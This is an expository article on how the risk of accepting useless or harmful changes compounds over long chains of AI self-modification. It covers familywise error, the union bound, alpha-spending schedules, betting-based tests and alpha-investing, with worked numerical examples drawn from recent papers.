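# How the risk of false acceptance adds up over long chains of self-modifications

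## How errors add up when an agent keeps accepting changes

A self-improving agent is a software system that changes parts of itself, such as its prompts, code or trained weights, and keeps the changes that seem to make it better at its task. It judges each change on a finite number of trials, so a change that does nothing may score well by luck, and a harmful change may too, though less often. The risk is small and easy to state for a single decision, but an agent that improves itself over thousands of steps takes it thousands of times, and each mistake becomes part of the system that the next change builds on.

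### The accept-or-reject loop

Most such agents repeat the same cycle. Some process, often a language model, proposes a changed version (the candidate) of the version now in use (the incumbent). The agent runs both on a set of tasks, compares their scores and applies an acceptance rule to decide whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. If it does, the next proposal builds on the new incumbent. Otherwise, the agent keeps the old one and tries a different change.

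*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a paper on acceptance rules for language-model agents, describes systems that rewrite their own prompts, collect reusable skills or edit the code that controls them. It observes that nearly all the research effort has gone into proposing better changes. The acceptance rule is usually just to keep a candidate if its score went up.

That line is a very lenient test. Suppose the agent scores both versions on 40 problems and their results differ on ten of them. If the candidate is actually no better or worse than the current version, each of those ten is a coin toss. The candidate comes out ahead if it wins six or more, which happens 38% of the time. An agent that met ten such candidates in a row, with fresh problems for each comparison, would have a 99% chance of adopting at least one. Many agents reuse the same problems from round to round, which adds a difficulty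 this calculation leaves out.

To say what counts as a mistake one needs a definition of "better". Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, start from a fixed distribution of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. The true performance of a version, U, is its average score over that distribution, and the true effect of a change is the difference

μ = U(candidate) − U(incumbent).

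A false acceptance occurs when the agent adopts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (μ ≤ 0). If true performance falls (μ < 0), it is also a harmful acceptance. Both papers call a false acceptance a "false commit" or "false commitment". The agent never observes μ, only an estimate of it from a sample of tasks, so nobody can count false acceptances just from the log of a working system.

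Wu and colleagues count a change with no effect on performance as an error because accepting it alters what the agent proposes next and what it spends its resources on. An engineer can often restore an old checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), but can't recover the computing time and may lose improvements the agent would have found without the change. Still, a hundred useless edits leave an agent much better off than a hundred damaging ones, and a figure for false acceptances doesn't show how many of them did harm.

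The definition also requires specifying what the agent is adopting. Suppose the agent lowers its learning rate, trains a copy of itself, and finds that the copy scores higher. Fresh test questions can show that this copy is better than the incumbent, but not that training at the lower rate is better in general, because another run with a different random seed might come out worse. To support that wider claim, the agent would have to repeat the training several times and compare the runs. If it adopts both the copy and the lower rate for future training after testing only the copy, it has accepted the second change without testing it.

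Two numbers describe an acceptance rule. The test level, α, is the maximum probability that a single test accepts a candidate that is not an improvement. The power is the probability that the test accepts a real improvement, and it depends on the size of the improvement and how much data the agent collects. A low test level alone does not make a rule useful, because a rule that rejects every candidate has a test level of zero but never lets the agent improve.

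### From one test to a thousand

Take the simplest bad case, a chain in which every candidate is useless, the tests are independent of one another, and each useless candidate passes with probability α. The agent gets through one test without error with probability 1 − α. It gets through n tests without error with probability (1 − α) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore

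1 − (1 − α)^n.

Statisticians call the probability of at least one false acceptance in the whole chain the familywise error rate (FWER). At α = 0.05, the conventional level in much of science, the FWER reaches 99.4% after 100 tests. At α = 0.001, which is fifty times stricter, it still reaches 63% after 1,000 tests.

| Test level α | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
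| 0.05 | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The chance of any false acceptance passes one half after about 0.69/α tests, where α is the significance level of each test and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That means 14 tests at α = 0.05 and 693 at α = 0.001. To keep the chance under 1% through 1,000 tests, an agent needs a level near 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

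The expected number of false acceptances is n times α. That gives five in 100 tests at the 0.05 level, or one in 1,000 tests at the 0.001 level. Even when the expected number is one, as in the second case, there is a 37% chance of no false acceptances and a 63% chance of at least one.

In the formula, n should count only the tests of candidates that are no better than the incumbent, because accepting a genuine improvement is not a false acceptance. Candidates that are clearly worse usually pass at a rate below α, so the formula overestimates the risk from them.

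Independence matters more. Successive tests in one agent may share a scoring program, a set of questions or a blind spot, so their errors can arrive together. Imagine 1,000 useless candidates at α = 0.001 whose tests all stand or fall together. The chance of any false acceptance is then only 0.1%, far below 63%, but when it happens the agent adopts all 1,000 useless changes. The expected count is one in both cases. Shared flaws make a clean run more likely and a bad run much worse. (An upper bound on the FWER that does without independence exists too: the sum of the test levels.)

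### Rejected candidates count too

The n in these formulas is the number of tests the agent runs, including tests of changes it rejects, because each test of a useless candidate could lead the agent to accept it by chance, whatever the outcomes of the other tests.

Suppose two agents each finish with ten accepted changes, both using α = 0.01. The first tested twelve candidates. If all twelve had been useless, it would have accepted an average of about one change per eight such runs, so nearly all ten must be real improvements. The second tested 1,000 candidates and would have accepted ten on average even if all of them had been useless. Its ten changes are therefore what we would expect from an agent that had found no improvements. A reader could not distinguish the two agents from a list of their accepted changes alone.

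Wu and colleagues count every confirmation test the agent opens, including tests that fail or that a crash interrupts, and restarting the program must not reset the count to zero. The agent may screen many ideas informally on development data without adding to the count, then run confirmation tests on fresh data for only the most promising. If it runs confirmation tests on twenty candidates in one round and adopts whichever passes, that counts as twenty tests. If the twenty candidates are independent and useless, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level is 64%.

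A long run can therefore carry a high risk of false acceptance even when the risk for each decision is low. The acceptance rule in *PACE* limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% (α) for each candidate, however often the agent checks the accumulating evidence and whenever it decides to stop. ZayxShawn states that this limit does not apply to the whole run, and that the expected number of false acceptances may grow by up to α with each useless candidate. If a rule used its full 5% every time, the chance of at least one false acceptance would exceed one half after fourteen independent tests of useless candidates. The actual chance can be lower because α is an upper limit.

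### How many of the proposals are any good

For an agent that makes thousands of small changes, the share of accepted changes that are mistakes may be more useful to know than the chance of any mistake in the chain. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share, which is taken as zero when the agent accepts nothing. It depends on the test's level and power, and on the share of proposals that were good, which no acceptance rule controls.

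Suppose an agent tests 10,000 proposals, of which 5% are real improvements, with a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05. On average, it accepts 400 of the 500 real improvements and 475 (5%) of the 9,500 other proposals. More than half of the changes it adopts are therefore useless or harmful, even though each test had only a 5% chance of passing a useless one.

| Share of proposals that are real improvements | Real improvements accepted | False acceptances | False share of all acceptances |
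|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |

With this power and test level, false acceptances outnumber correct ones once fewer than about 5.9% of proposals are good. A long chain may well drift in that direction. If the agent finds the easy improvements first, a smaller share of its later proposals will be good, and the share of bad acceptances will rise even though the rule has not changed. The remaining improvements will probably also be smaller, and so harder to detect. In the case where 5% of proposals are good, if power drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent accepts 100 real improvements alongside the same 475 false ones, and 83% of its acceptances are mistakes.

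A stricter test greatly reduces the share of acceptances that are false, provided the agent can gather enough data to maintain the test's power. At α = 0.001 and a power of 0.8, the 5% case gives 400 real improvements and between nine and ten false acceptances. That is an FDR of a little over 2%, which most engineers would accept. But if the tests are independent, the FWER, the chance of at least one false acceptance among the 9,500 useless proposals, is above 99.99%.

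Which measure to use depends on how much harm one bad change can do. If the worst outcome is a slightly clumsier prompt, a few errors among hundreds of gains are tolerable, though their effect on total performance depends on the number and size of the gains and losses. If one bad change can permanently ruin the system, a low average share of errors provides little reassurance. The people who first asked about long chains of changes were concerned with ruinous ones, so they looked for something stronger than a test.

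### Proofs, and small risks that multiply

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that rewrites itself only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful, rather than relying on trial scores. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the proof must show that making the change is better than carrying on as before, which includes searching for further proofs. The machine can operate in an unpredictable world by using a probabilistic model to prove statements about what to expect. In practice, both the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

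Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why proof might be worth the effort in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky asked how an AI with access to its own source code could avoid accidentally damaging its goals, and compared the problem to designing a chip with 155 million transistors that cannot be patched afterwards. Chip engineers use formal proofs and have a simple program check them, because a person reading billions of steps would miss an error. A formal proof with ten billion steps, checked this way, is as reliable as one with ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that applied this method to its own code might keep its goals stable through a large number of self-modifications, and cited Schmidhuber's paper for a related idea.

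The chapter explains why proof is attractive. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's June 2013 post announcing a technical paper on research with Marcello Herreshoff, makes the corresponding case against testing. The post's aim is for the total probability of catastrophe to have no "significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". Such a component is a fresh chance of failure at each step, even if every earlier step went well. These chances compound as false acceptances do. If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of disaster somewhere in a million modifications is 63%, and surviving a billion modifications is practically impossible.

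The post argues that measuring average performance on a set of test problems, as an evolutionary algorithm does, is unsuitable for any change that could cause catastrophic failure, such as a change to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. A proof can also mislead if its axioms are false, but all the proofs in a chain can share the same axioms, so the agent takes that risk only once. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, and the checking is sound, the chance of trouble from that source is about 1% whether the agent makes ten modifications or ten billion. With an independent 1% risk at every step, the chance of avoiding failure falls below 50% after 69 steps.

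Yudkowsky proposed that an AI rely on proof only for certain kinds of self-modification during some stages of development. The proposal depends on the fact that a program's early changes to itself take place inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. He also concedes in the post that the paper's formal agents are very far from how a realistic AI would work.

Proof is difficult even for such idealised agents. The paper studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves, including in their goals. To trust its successors through logic alone, such an agent must prove that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb obstructs this proof when the successor reasons from the same axioms, a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle. They found technical ways around it in some settings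 but left open how an agent that reasons in probabilities should decide which changes to approve. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) continues work on that problem and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

The arithmetic in the argument against testing is correct, but the argument assumes that the risk at each step stays above some fixed floor. An agent could instead make its tests stricter as it goes. If the chances of failure at each step shrink fast enough to add up to 5% over an endless chain, the agent has at least a 95% chance of never failing. Wu and colleagues make this point against the belief that any nonzero error rate must end in failure. However, an agent may not have the resources to keep making its tests stricter.

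The argument also treats a failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic for most false acceptances. An agent that adopts a slightly worse prompt may replace it fifty changes later, ending the loss. The assumption is more realistic for a change to the machinery that judges candidates, because the damaged machinery would then have to detect its own damage. Wu and colleagues guard against this by placing the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of risk already used in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Their guarantee holds only if that layer works as intended. This precaution is sensible, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover some of the changes that worried Yudkowsky most.

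Wu and colleagues propose keeping the structure of the Gödel machine but replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. The certificate is strong evidence, from data gathered after the candidate is fixed, that the candidate beats the incumbent on a stated measure. It establishes less than Schmidhuber's proof would, because it covers only one measure of performance, doesn't account for the agent's entire future, and may be wrong. But an agent can obtain one for a system far too complicated to prove anything about. The open question is whether statistical tests can replace proofs over thousands of changes, keeping the total risk low while still letting real improvements through and without needing too many resources.

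## Bounding the chance of even one false acceptance

To keep the total risk of a long chain within a fixed limit, an agent needs a schedule for making its tests stricter and a bound on the total risk that holds even when the tests depend on one another. One inequality, which takes a few lines to prove, gives this bound and leads directly to a schedule.

### The union bound

Take one complete run of an agent and count its false acceptances. Next to the count, write 1 if the run contains at least one false acceptance and 0 if it contains none. The second number is never larger than the first, so its average over all possible runs is no larger either. The average of the second number is the probability of at least one false acceptance. The average count is the sum of the error probabilities of the individual tests, because averages add. Therefore

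P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ P(error at test 1) + P(error at test 2) + P(error at test 3) + …

This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Averages add whether or not the quantities are independent, so the bound holds without assuming independence. If the test levels add up to 5%, the familywise error rate is at most 5%.

The union bound still holds when tests are dependent, but it can overstate the risk. Suppose two tests each have a 1% chance of accepting a useless candidate. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 2% if the errors never coincide, 1.99% if they are independent and 1% if they always coincide. The union bound is 2% in all three cases.

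An agent would gain very little from knowing that its tests were independent. It could use the Šidák correction, which tests each of K candidates at level 1 − (1 − d)^(1/K), where d is the total risk allowed. For 10,000 tests and a total risk of 5%, the level for each test would be 0.00000513, compared with 0.000005 under the union bound. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, tried a version of this correction for hypotheses that arrive one at a time and found a negligible gain in power. They also point out that if the test levels add up to d, the expected number of false acceptances is at most d, which is a stronger guarantee than limiting the chance of even one to d. At d = 0.05, twenty such chains would contain at most one false acceptance in total on average, however long they ran.

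### Dividing the error budget

The total d is the agent's error budget, and under the union bound the agent can divide it among the tests in any way. The simplest division is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of K tests the level d/K. The agent has to choose K in advance, and the budget is used up after K tests.

An agent that doesn't know how many tests it will run can give test number k the level d/[k(k+1)]. The first test then gets 1/2 of d, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. Each fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so all but the first and last terms cancel in the sum. The levels of the first K tests therefore add up to d × [1 − 1/(K+1)], which is always less than d.

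Harmonic shares fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent can use them only for a chosen number of tests, K. It sets the level of test k to d/(k × H_K), where H_K is the sum of the first K terms. For K = 10,000, H_K is about 9.79.

A small change to the harmonic rule removes the need for a fixed end. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) sets the k-th level to d/[Z × k × log²(k+1)], where log is the natural logarithm and Z, about 3.39, is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. The table compares the levels at d = 0.05, with K = 10,000 for the two rules that need a K.

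| Schedule | 1st test | 100th test | 10,000th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, d/K | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Harmonic shares, d/(k × H_K) | 1 in 196 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 1.96 million |
| d/[k(k+1)] | 1 in 40 | 1 in 202,000 | 1 in 2.0 billion |
| Sengupta's schedule | 1 in 33 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 57 million |

ZayxShawn rejects such corrections for self-improving agents, partly because they "must know the number of tests in advance". Of the four schedules, only equal and harmonic shares have this requirement. ZayxShawn's more serious objection is that the corrections cause an agent to miss real gains.

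No schedule is best for every chain. Tian and Ramdas analysed shares proportional to 1/k^q for a stream in which real effects occur at random. The best q gets closer to 1 as the stream gets longer, but at q = 1 the shares would no longer have a finite sum. In a short stream, a q near 1 wastes budget on tests that never happen. An agent that expects to find its best improvements early has a reason to give early tests larger shares. It can also give a larger share to a candidate that looked promising in development, as long as it sets the share before seeing the confirmation data and keeps the total within d.

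### Spending across tests and across looks

For an agent that keeps changing itself, "alpha-spending" means dividing an error allowance among tests of different candidate modifications. In clinical trials, statisticians usually use the term to mean dividing one test's error allowance among several looks at the accumulating data. For example, researchers comparing a drug with a placebo might check the results five times, allowing a 1% chance of error each time, so that they can stop early if the drug clearly works.

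The agent may need to divide its error allowance both among candidates and among repeated looks at each candidate's results. If it gives a candidate the level 0.000005 and plans five looks, it could allow 0.000001 per look. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, call this arrangement "doubly sequential" because there is a sequence of experiments and a sequence of looks within each one. A rule can handle repeated looks perfectly without limiting the risk of false acceptance over the whole chain, as *PACE* does.

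### A guarantee for an endless chain

The union bound needs a limit on the error probability of every test, and that limit is not obvious for a self-improving agent. The tenth candidate depends on which of the first nine the agent accepted, and those decisions depended partly on chance. Theorem 1 in the September 2026 revision of the Statistical Gödel Machine paper (Wu et al., first posted in October 2025) handles this dependence in three steps.

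The theorem requires each test to be conditionally valid. The history just before test k includes the current incumbent, the new candidate and every earlier result. Given any such history in which the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the test must accept the candidate with probability at most α_k. The history may have shaped the candidate in any way, including through earlier mistakes, but the candidate must be final before the agent draws the data used to test it.

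The agent must also set α_k before it sees the results of test k, and the levels must add up to no more than d along every path the chain could take. Suppose the agent allots 0.0001 to a test and gets p = 0.0003, meaning that a useless candidate would do this well at most three times in 10,000. The agent may not then raise the allotment to 0.0005. If it could raise levels after seeing results, it would in effect run every test at the level of its whole remaining budget.

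**The countable union bound.** Averaging the conditional limit over all possible histories shows that the probability of a false acceptance at test k is at most the average value of α_k. By the union bound, the probability of ever making a false acceptance is at most the sum of these averages, which is at most d because the levels sum to at most d on every path. This holds for an infinite list of tests as well as a finite one.

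With probability at least 1 − d, the chain contains no false acceptance. In that case, every accepted change raises the agent's true performance U and every rejection leaves it unchanged. As a corollary, U never falls, however long the agent runs, though it isn't guaranteed to rise.

To guarantee a total amount of improvement, the agent has to certify the size of each gain as well as its direction. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an acceptance rule that does this for agents that edit the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. The rule estimates how much a candidate gains on tasks the current version fails, then subtracts the most it could have lost on tasks the current version handles and an allowance for sampling error. The agent adopts the candidate only if the remainder is positive. If the error probabilities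 of all the steps add up to at most 5%, then with probability at least 95% the total improvement is at least the sum of the adopted candidates' remainders. For example, forty acceptances with a certified gain of 0.002 each would, with that probability, raise performance by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here too the steps need not be independent.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that little of the statistics behind these results is new. Tian and Ramdas had already covered alpha-spending across an endless stream of tests, and they trace the name to Dean Foster and Robert Stine, who mentioned the method in passing in 2008. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, their system made the same decisions as standard alpha-spending. Their contribution is to set out what a system that rewrites itself must do for the standard guarantee to apply.

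An earlier example of repeated, statistically checked self-improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that uses a fifth of the data to pick a single candidate policy and the rest for one safety test. The candidate passes only if the test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that it performs at least as well as a chosen baseline. Otherwise the algorithm returns "no solution found". A loop called Daedalus repeats the procedure, collecting new data with the best policy accepted so far.

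The 2015 paper gave the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds of this loop as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, the union bound. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and is uninformative from then on. Thomas left open whether the slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds, since the rounds share training data and so are not independent. Under the conditional validity that Wu and colleagues require, the lower limit holds for a fixed schedule, because the chance of avoiding a false acceptance at each test is at least 1 − α_k regardless of earlier results. For 10,000 equal shares of a 5% budget, it reduces the limit on the total risk from 5% to 4.88%.

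Whether an acceptance counts as an error also depends on the baseline. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the baseline at the estimated performance of the initial policy, so a policy that fell from a later peak back to the starting level would not count as an error. Wu and colleagues instead compare every candidate with the current incumbent.

### Conditions that can fail

The corollary holds only if the objective stays fixed. Suppose an agent's users bring different tasks in February than in January, and three successive versions of the agent would score as follows.

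| Version | January tasks | February tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

The agent adopts version 2 in January because it scores 60 to version 1's 50, and version 3 in February because it scores 50 to version 2's 45. Both decisions were correct when the agent made them, yet version 3 is worse than version 1 on both sets of tasks. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting the accumulated shift from the certified gains, so a large enough shift would cancel those gains.

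The agent's own edits can cause the shift. A customer-service agent with a new prompt may draw different questions from its users, so the tasks it faces after the change are not the ones it tested the change on. Sengupta, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, builds on Wu and colleagues' gate and lowers the estimated gain to allow for this effect. Sengupta doesn't prove that the resulting system is safe, and calls the question open. The system also tolerates a small possible loss in each accepted candidate. A tolerance of 0.001 would permit a total fall of 0.1 over 100 acceptances, so the corollary doesn't hold for a chain that accepts candidates on those terms, even if every test works as intended.

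The agent must also leave the evaluator unchanged and count every confirmation test, including those that candidates fail. If it advanced k in the d/[k(k+1)] schedule only after an acceptance, it could keep testing at the opening level of 1 in 40 and would probably accept at least one of the first 30 useless candidates.

### Testing by betting

Running tasks uses most of the resources in a test, so an agent can save resources by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. But if it checks an ordinary test for significance at the 5% level after every task and never runs out of tasks, it is certain to accept a useless candidate eventually. An e-process avoids this problem by tracking the evidence as a gambler's wealth.

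*PACE* uses one of the simplest versions. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets only on tasks where exactly one of the incumbent and the candidate succeeds, each time staking half of the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The agent accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a test level of 0.05.

Suppose the candidate wins twice, loses once, wins three times, loses again and then wins six in a row. The wealth goes

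1 → 1.5 → 2.25 → 1.13 → 1.69 → 2.53 → 3.80 → 1.90 → 2.85 → 4.27 → 6.41 → 9.61 → 14.4 → 21.6

and the agent accepts after 13 informative tasks. Had the candidate won every time, eight would have been enough.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each bet with probability at most one half. The average multiplier is then at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so no plan for when to stop can raise the gambler's average final wealth above 1. If the gambler plans to stop on first reaching 20 and gets there with probability p, the average final wealth is at least 20p. That average can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. The same reasoning with 1/α in place of 20 gives Ville's inequality, which says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The agent can therefore check its wealth after every task and stop whenever it likes.

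To protect a whole chain, the agent gives test k the threshold 1/α_k instead of 20. In a chain of 10,000 tests with equal shares of a 5% budget, each threshold is 200,000, which takes 31 straight wins to reach instead of eight. If test k gets a share of d/[k(k+1)] instead, the threshold at the 10,000th test is about two billion, which takes 53 straight wins. That threshold is about a hundred million times the original 20, but the shortest possible test is less than seven times as long, because each win multiplies the wealth.

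The wealth has to be reset to 1 for each candidate. In the October 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper, the procedure carried a single wealth from round to round and accepted a candidate whenever that wealth was at least 1/d. A real improvement could push the wealth above the threshold, and the next candidate could then be accepted on its predecessor's evidence, even if it was useless. In the revised version, every candidate starts with a wealth of 1 and has its own threshold.

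Ville's inequality limits false acceptances but doesn't ensure that a good candidate passes. With a stake of one half, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the informative tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is clearly better than the incumbent, but the wealth will usually shrink toward zero. With a stake of one fifth, the break-even point falls to about 55%, but a strong candidate takes longer to be accepted. An agent therefore needs small stakes and a lot of data to detect small improvements.

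### The price of a longer chain

Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much data is enough when the agent fixes the sample size in advance. Let each paired observation be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on one task, a number between −1 and 1. Let m be the true average gain, a the test level and b the chance of missing the improvement.

The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent observations of this kind exceeds its true value by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/2), and the same limit applies to falling short. The agent keeps false acceptances below a by requiring an observed average above √(2 log(1/a)/n). To keep misses below b, it must also allow for bad luck of size √(2 log(1/b)/n). The true gain has to cover both amounts, so the agent needs

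n = (2/m²) × (√log(1/a) + √log(1/b))².

In this example, the gain is one percentage point (m = 0.01), the chance of missing it is 10% (b = 0.1), and the total chance of even one false acceptance is limited to 5%.

| Test | Level a | Paired observations |
|---|---|---|
| A single test on its own | 0.05 | 211,000 |
| Any of 10,000 tests, equal shares | 0.05/10,000 | 502,000 |
| The 10,000th test, harmonic shares | about 1 in 1.96 million | 567,000 |
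| The 10,000th test, Sengupta's schedule | about 1 in 57 million | 660,000 |
| The 10,000th test, d/[k(k+1)] | about 1 in 2.0 billion | 755,000 |

Dividing the allowed risk equally among 10,000 tests takes about 2.4 times as much data per test as running each one at the 0.05 level. If test k instead gets a share of d/[k(k+1)], the last test takes 3.6 times as much. The data needed per test depends on the length of the chain only through a logarithm, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. A single test at the 0.05 level needs 844,000 observations to detect a gain of half a percentage point. That is more than each test in a chain of one billion would need to detect a gain of one percentage point (816,000 with equal shares). For a gain of a tenth of a percentage point, the single test needs 21 million.

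Ten thousand tests take about 5.0 billion paired observations in total with equal shares, about 7.0 billion with shares of d/[k(k+1)], and 2.1 billion without any correction. An agent can avoid much of this sampling by screening out weak candidates on development data before it starts a confirmation test.

These figures are high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores. Two versions of an agent often agree on most tasks. If their results differ on only 10% of tasks, a standard paired test can detect the same one-point gain with about 8,600 observations at the 0.05 level, 32,000 at 0.05/10,000, and 55,000 at the level d/[k(k+1)] sets for the 10,000th step. All three numbers are far smaller than the Hoeffding figures, but the last is more than six times the first, so a long chain increases the number of observations by a larger proportion when the test is efficient.

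Whether an agent can get enough data for these tests depends on where the data comes from. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, consider language-model agents that carry out statistical analyses, such as deciding whether two drug products are equivalent. A new version is deployed only if a test on freshly simulated data shows that its false positive rate is below a fixed limit. The allowed chance of wrongly accepting the r-th update is proportional to 1/r², which keeps the chance of ever deploying a version over the limit below a chosen total, however developers or the agent itself come up with the updates. The paper sets the limit at 4.52% and the total risk at 0.5%. For a version whose true rate is one percentage point under the limit, its formula implies that about 23,000 simulated datasets per scenario are enough at the first update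 and about 90,000 at the 10,000th. Since the data comes from a simulator, the increase requires only more computing time.

An agent with a fixed supply of data for each test is much worse off. In the example where two versions differ on 10% of tasks, suppose the agent uses 8,600 observations for every test, which gives it a 90% chance of detecting the improvement at the 0.05 level. At a level of 0.05/10,000, that chance drops to about 7%. At the 10,000th step of d/[k(k+1)], it drops to less than 0.1%. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available to each test is capped in a certain way, an agent that divides its error budget like this will accept only finitely many modifications, even in an endless chain.

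Robertson and colleagues give an example of the same loss in real data. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium disables mouse genes one by one and records the effects. Its database supplied 172,328 tests of whether a disabled gene altered some trait. At an uncorrected level of 0.05, 35,575 tests were positive. On average, chance alone would produce at most about 8,600 of these, so the database probably contains at least 27,000 real effects. Alpha-spending found 795. The mice had already been measured, so researchers could not use larger samples to make up for the stricter levels. Alpha-spending also kept lowering the levels, no matter how many real effects the earlier tests had found.

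## Rules that earn back error allowance

An agent with a fixed error budget regains none of it when it finds a real improvement, and its test levels shrink toward zero until almost no real improvement can pass. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) called this alpha-death in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*.

Spending rules are so strict because they limit the chance of even one false acceptance, as Xu and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*. Some agents can tolerate mistakes as long as the mistakes stay a small share of the modifications they accept. Each acceptance raises the number of mistakes such an agent can tolerate, so it can add to its error allowance each time.

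### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, turned this idea into a rule. The agent starts with an allowance, its alpha-wealth, equal to the target error rate, here 0.05. It picks a level a for each test. If the candidate fails, the agent pays a/(1 − a), and it may not pick a level whose charge it couldn't afford. If the candidate passes, the agent pays nothing and earns 0.05. Three failures followed by a success, all at level 0.01, would take the wealth through

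0.05 → 0.0399 → 0.0298 → 0.0197 → 0.0697.

(Alpha-wealth is separate from the gambler's wealth in an e-process, which measures the evidence for a single candidate.)

The charge is slightly more than a for a reason. A useless candidate passes with probability at most a and fails with probability at least 1 − a, so testing it costs the agent at least (1 − a) × a/(1 − a) = a on average. Over the whole chain, the average total charge is therefore at least the average number of false acceptances. But the agent can't pay more than its starting wealth plus its earnings, which come to 0.05 × (1 + the number of acceptances). Therefore

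average number of false acceptances ≤ 0.05 × (1 + average number of acceptances).

An agent that accepts an average of 1,999 changes accepts an average of at most 100 false ones. The argument assumes only the conditional validity that Wu and colleagues require, so it holds even when earlier results have influenced the candidates.

The ratio of these two averages, with the 1 included in the denominator, is the modified false discovery rate (mFDR). The FDR itself is the average, across runs, of the share of acceptances that are false, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose nine runs in ten accept a single, useless change, and the tenth accepts 1,000 changes, all real. Only 9 of 1,009 acceptances are false, so the mFDR is below 1%. The FDR is 90%, because the false share is 100% in nine runs out of ten. Foster and Stine acknowledge that the mFDR is the weaker criterion, but they partly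 make up for this by showing that the limit holds at every acceptance.

In Foster and Stine's rule, choosing a test's level also fixes the deduction from the error allowance. Aharoni and Rosset's *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) lets the agent set the two separately and still controls the mFDR. Each test deducts φ, pass or fail, and an acceptance can add back up to φ + 0.05 or φ/a + 0.05 − 1, whichever is smaller, where a is the level. If the deduction equals the level, the limit is 0.05. With Foster and Stine's deduction, the two limits are equal.

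### From LOND to LORD++

*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) gave the first two rules that control the false discovery rate (FDR) itself in an endless stream of tests. Both start from a list of shares that add up to 0.05. LOND (levels based on number of discoveries) multiplies the current test's share by one plus the number of acceptances so far. LORD (levels based on recent discovery) returns to the top of the list after each acceptance.

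If the shares are 0.05/[k(k+1)] and every tenth test ends in an acceptance, LOND runs the 100th test at a level of about 0.00005 and the 1,000th at about 0.000005. Its levels still shrink toward zero because the shares fall faster than the acceptances accumulate. LORD runs the first test after each acceptance at 0.025 and the tenth at 0.00045, no matter how long the chain already is.

LORD in this form forgets every acceptance but the latest. Javanmard and Montanari later let each past acceptance go on paying into the current level, and Ramdas, Yang and colleagues raised the payments to get LORD++. Its level for test t is

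α_t = s₀γ_t + (α − s₀)γ_{t−τ₁} + α(γ_{t−τ₂} + γ_{t−τ₃} + …).

Here α is the target rate and s₀ is the starting error allowance. The weights γ₁, γ₂, … add up to one, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the past acceptances. Each acceptance adds α to the error allowance, which the agent spreads over later tests according to the weights. The first acceptance adds only α − s₀, because it doesn't increase the denominator of the false share, which the rules already set to 1 when there are no acceptances.

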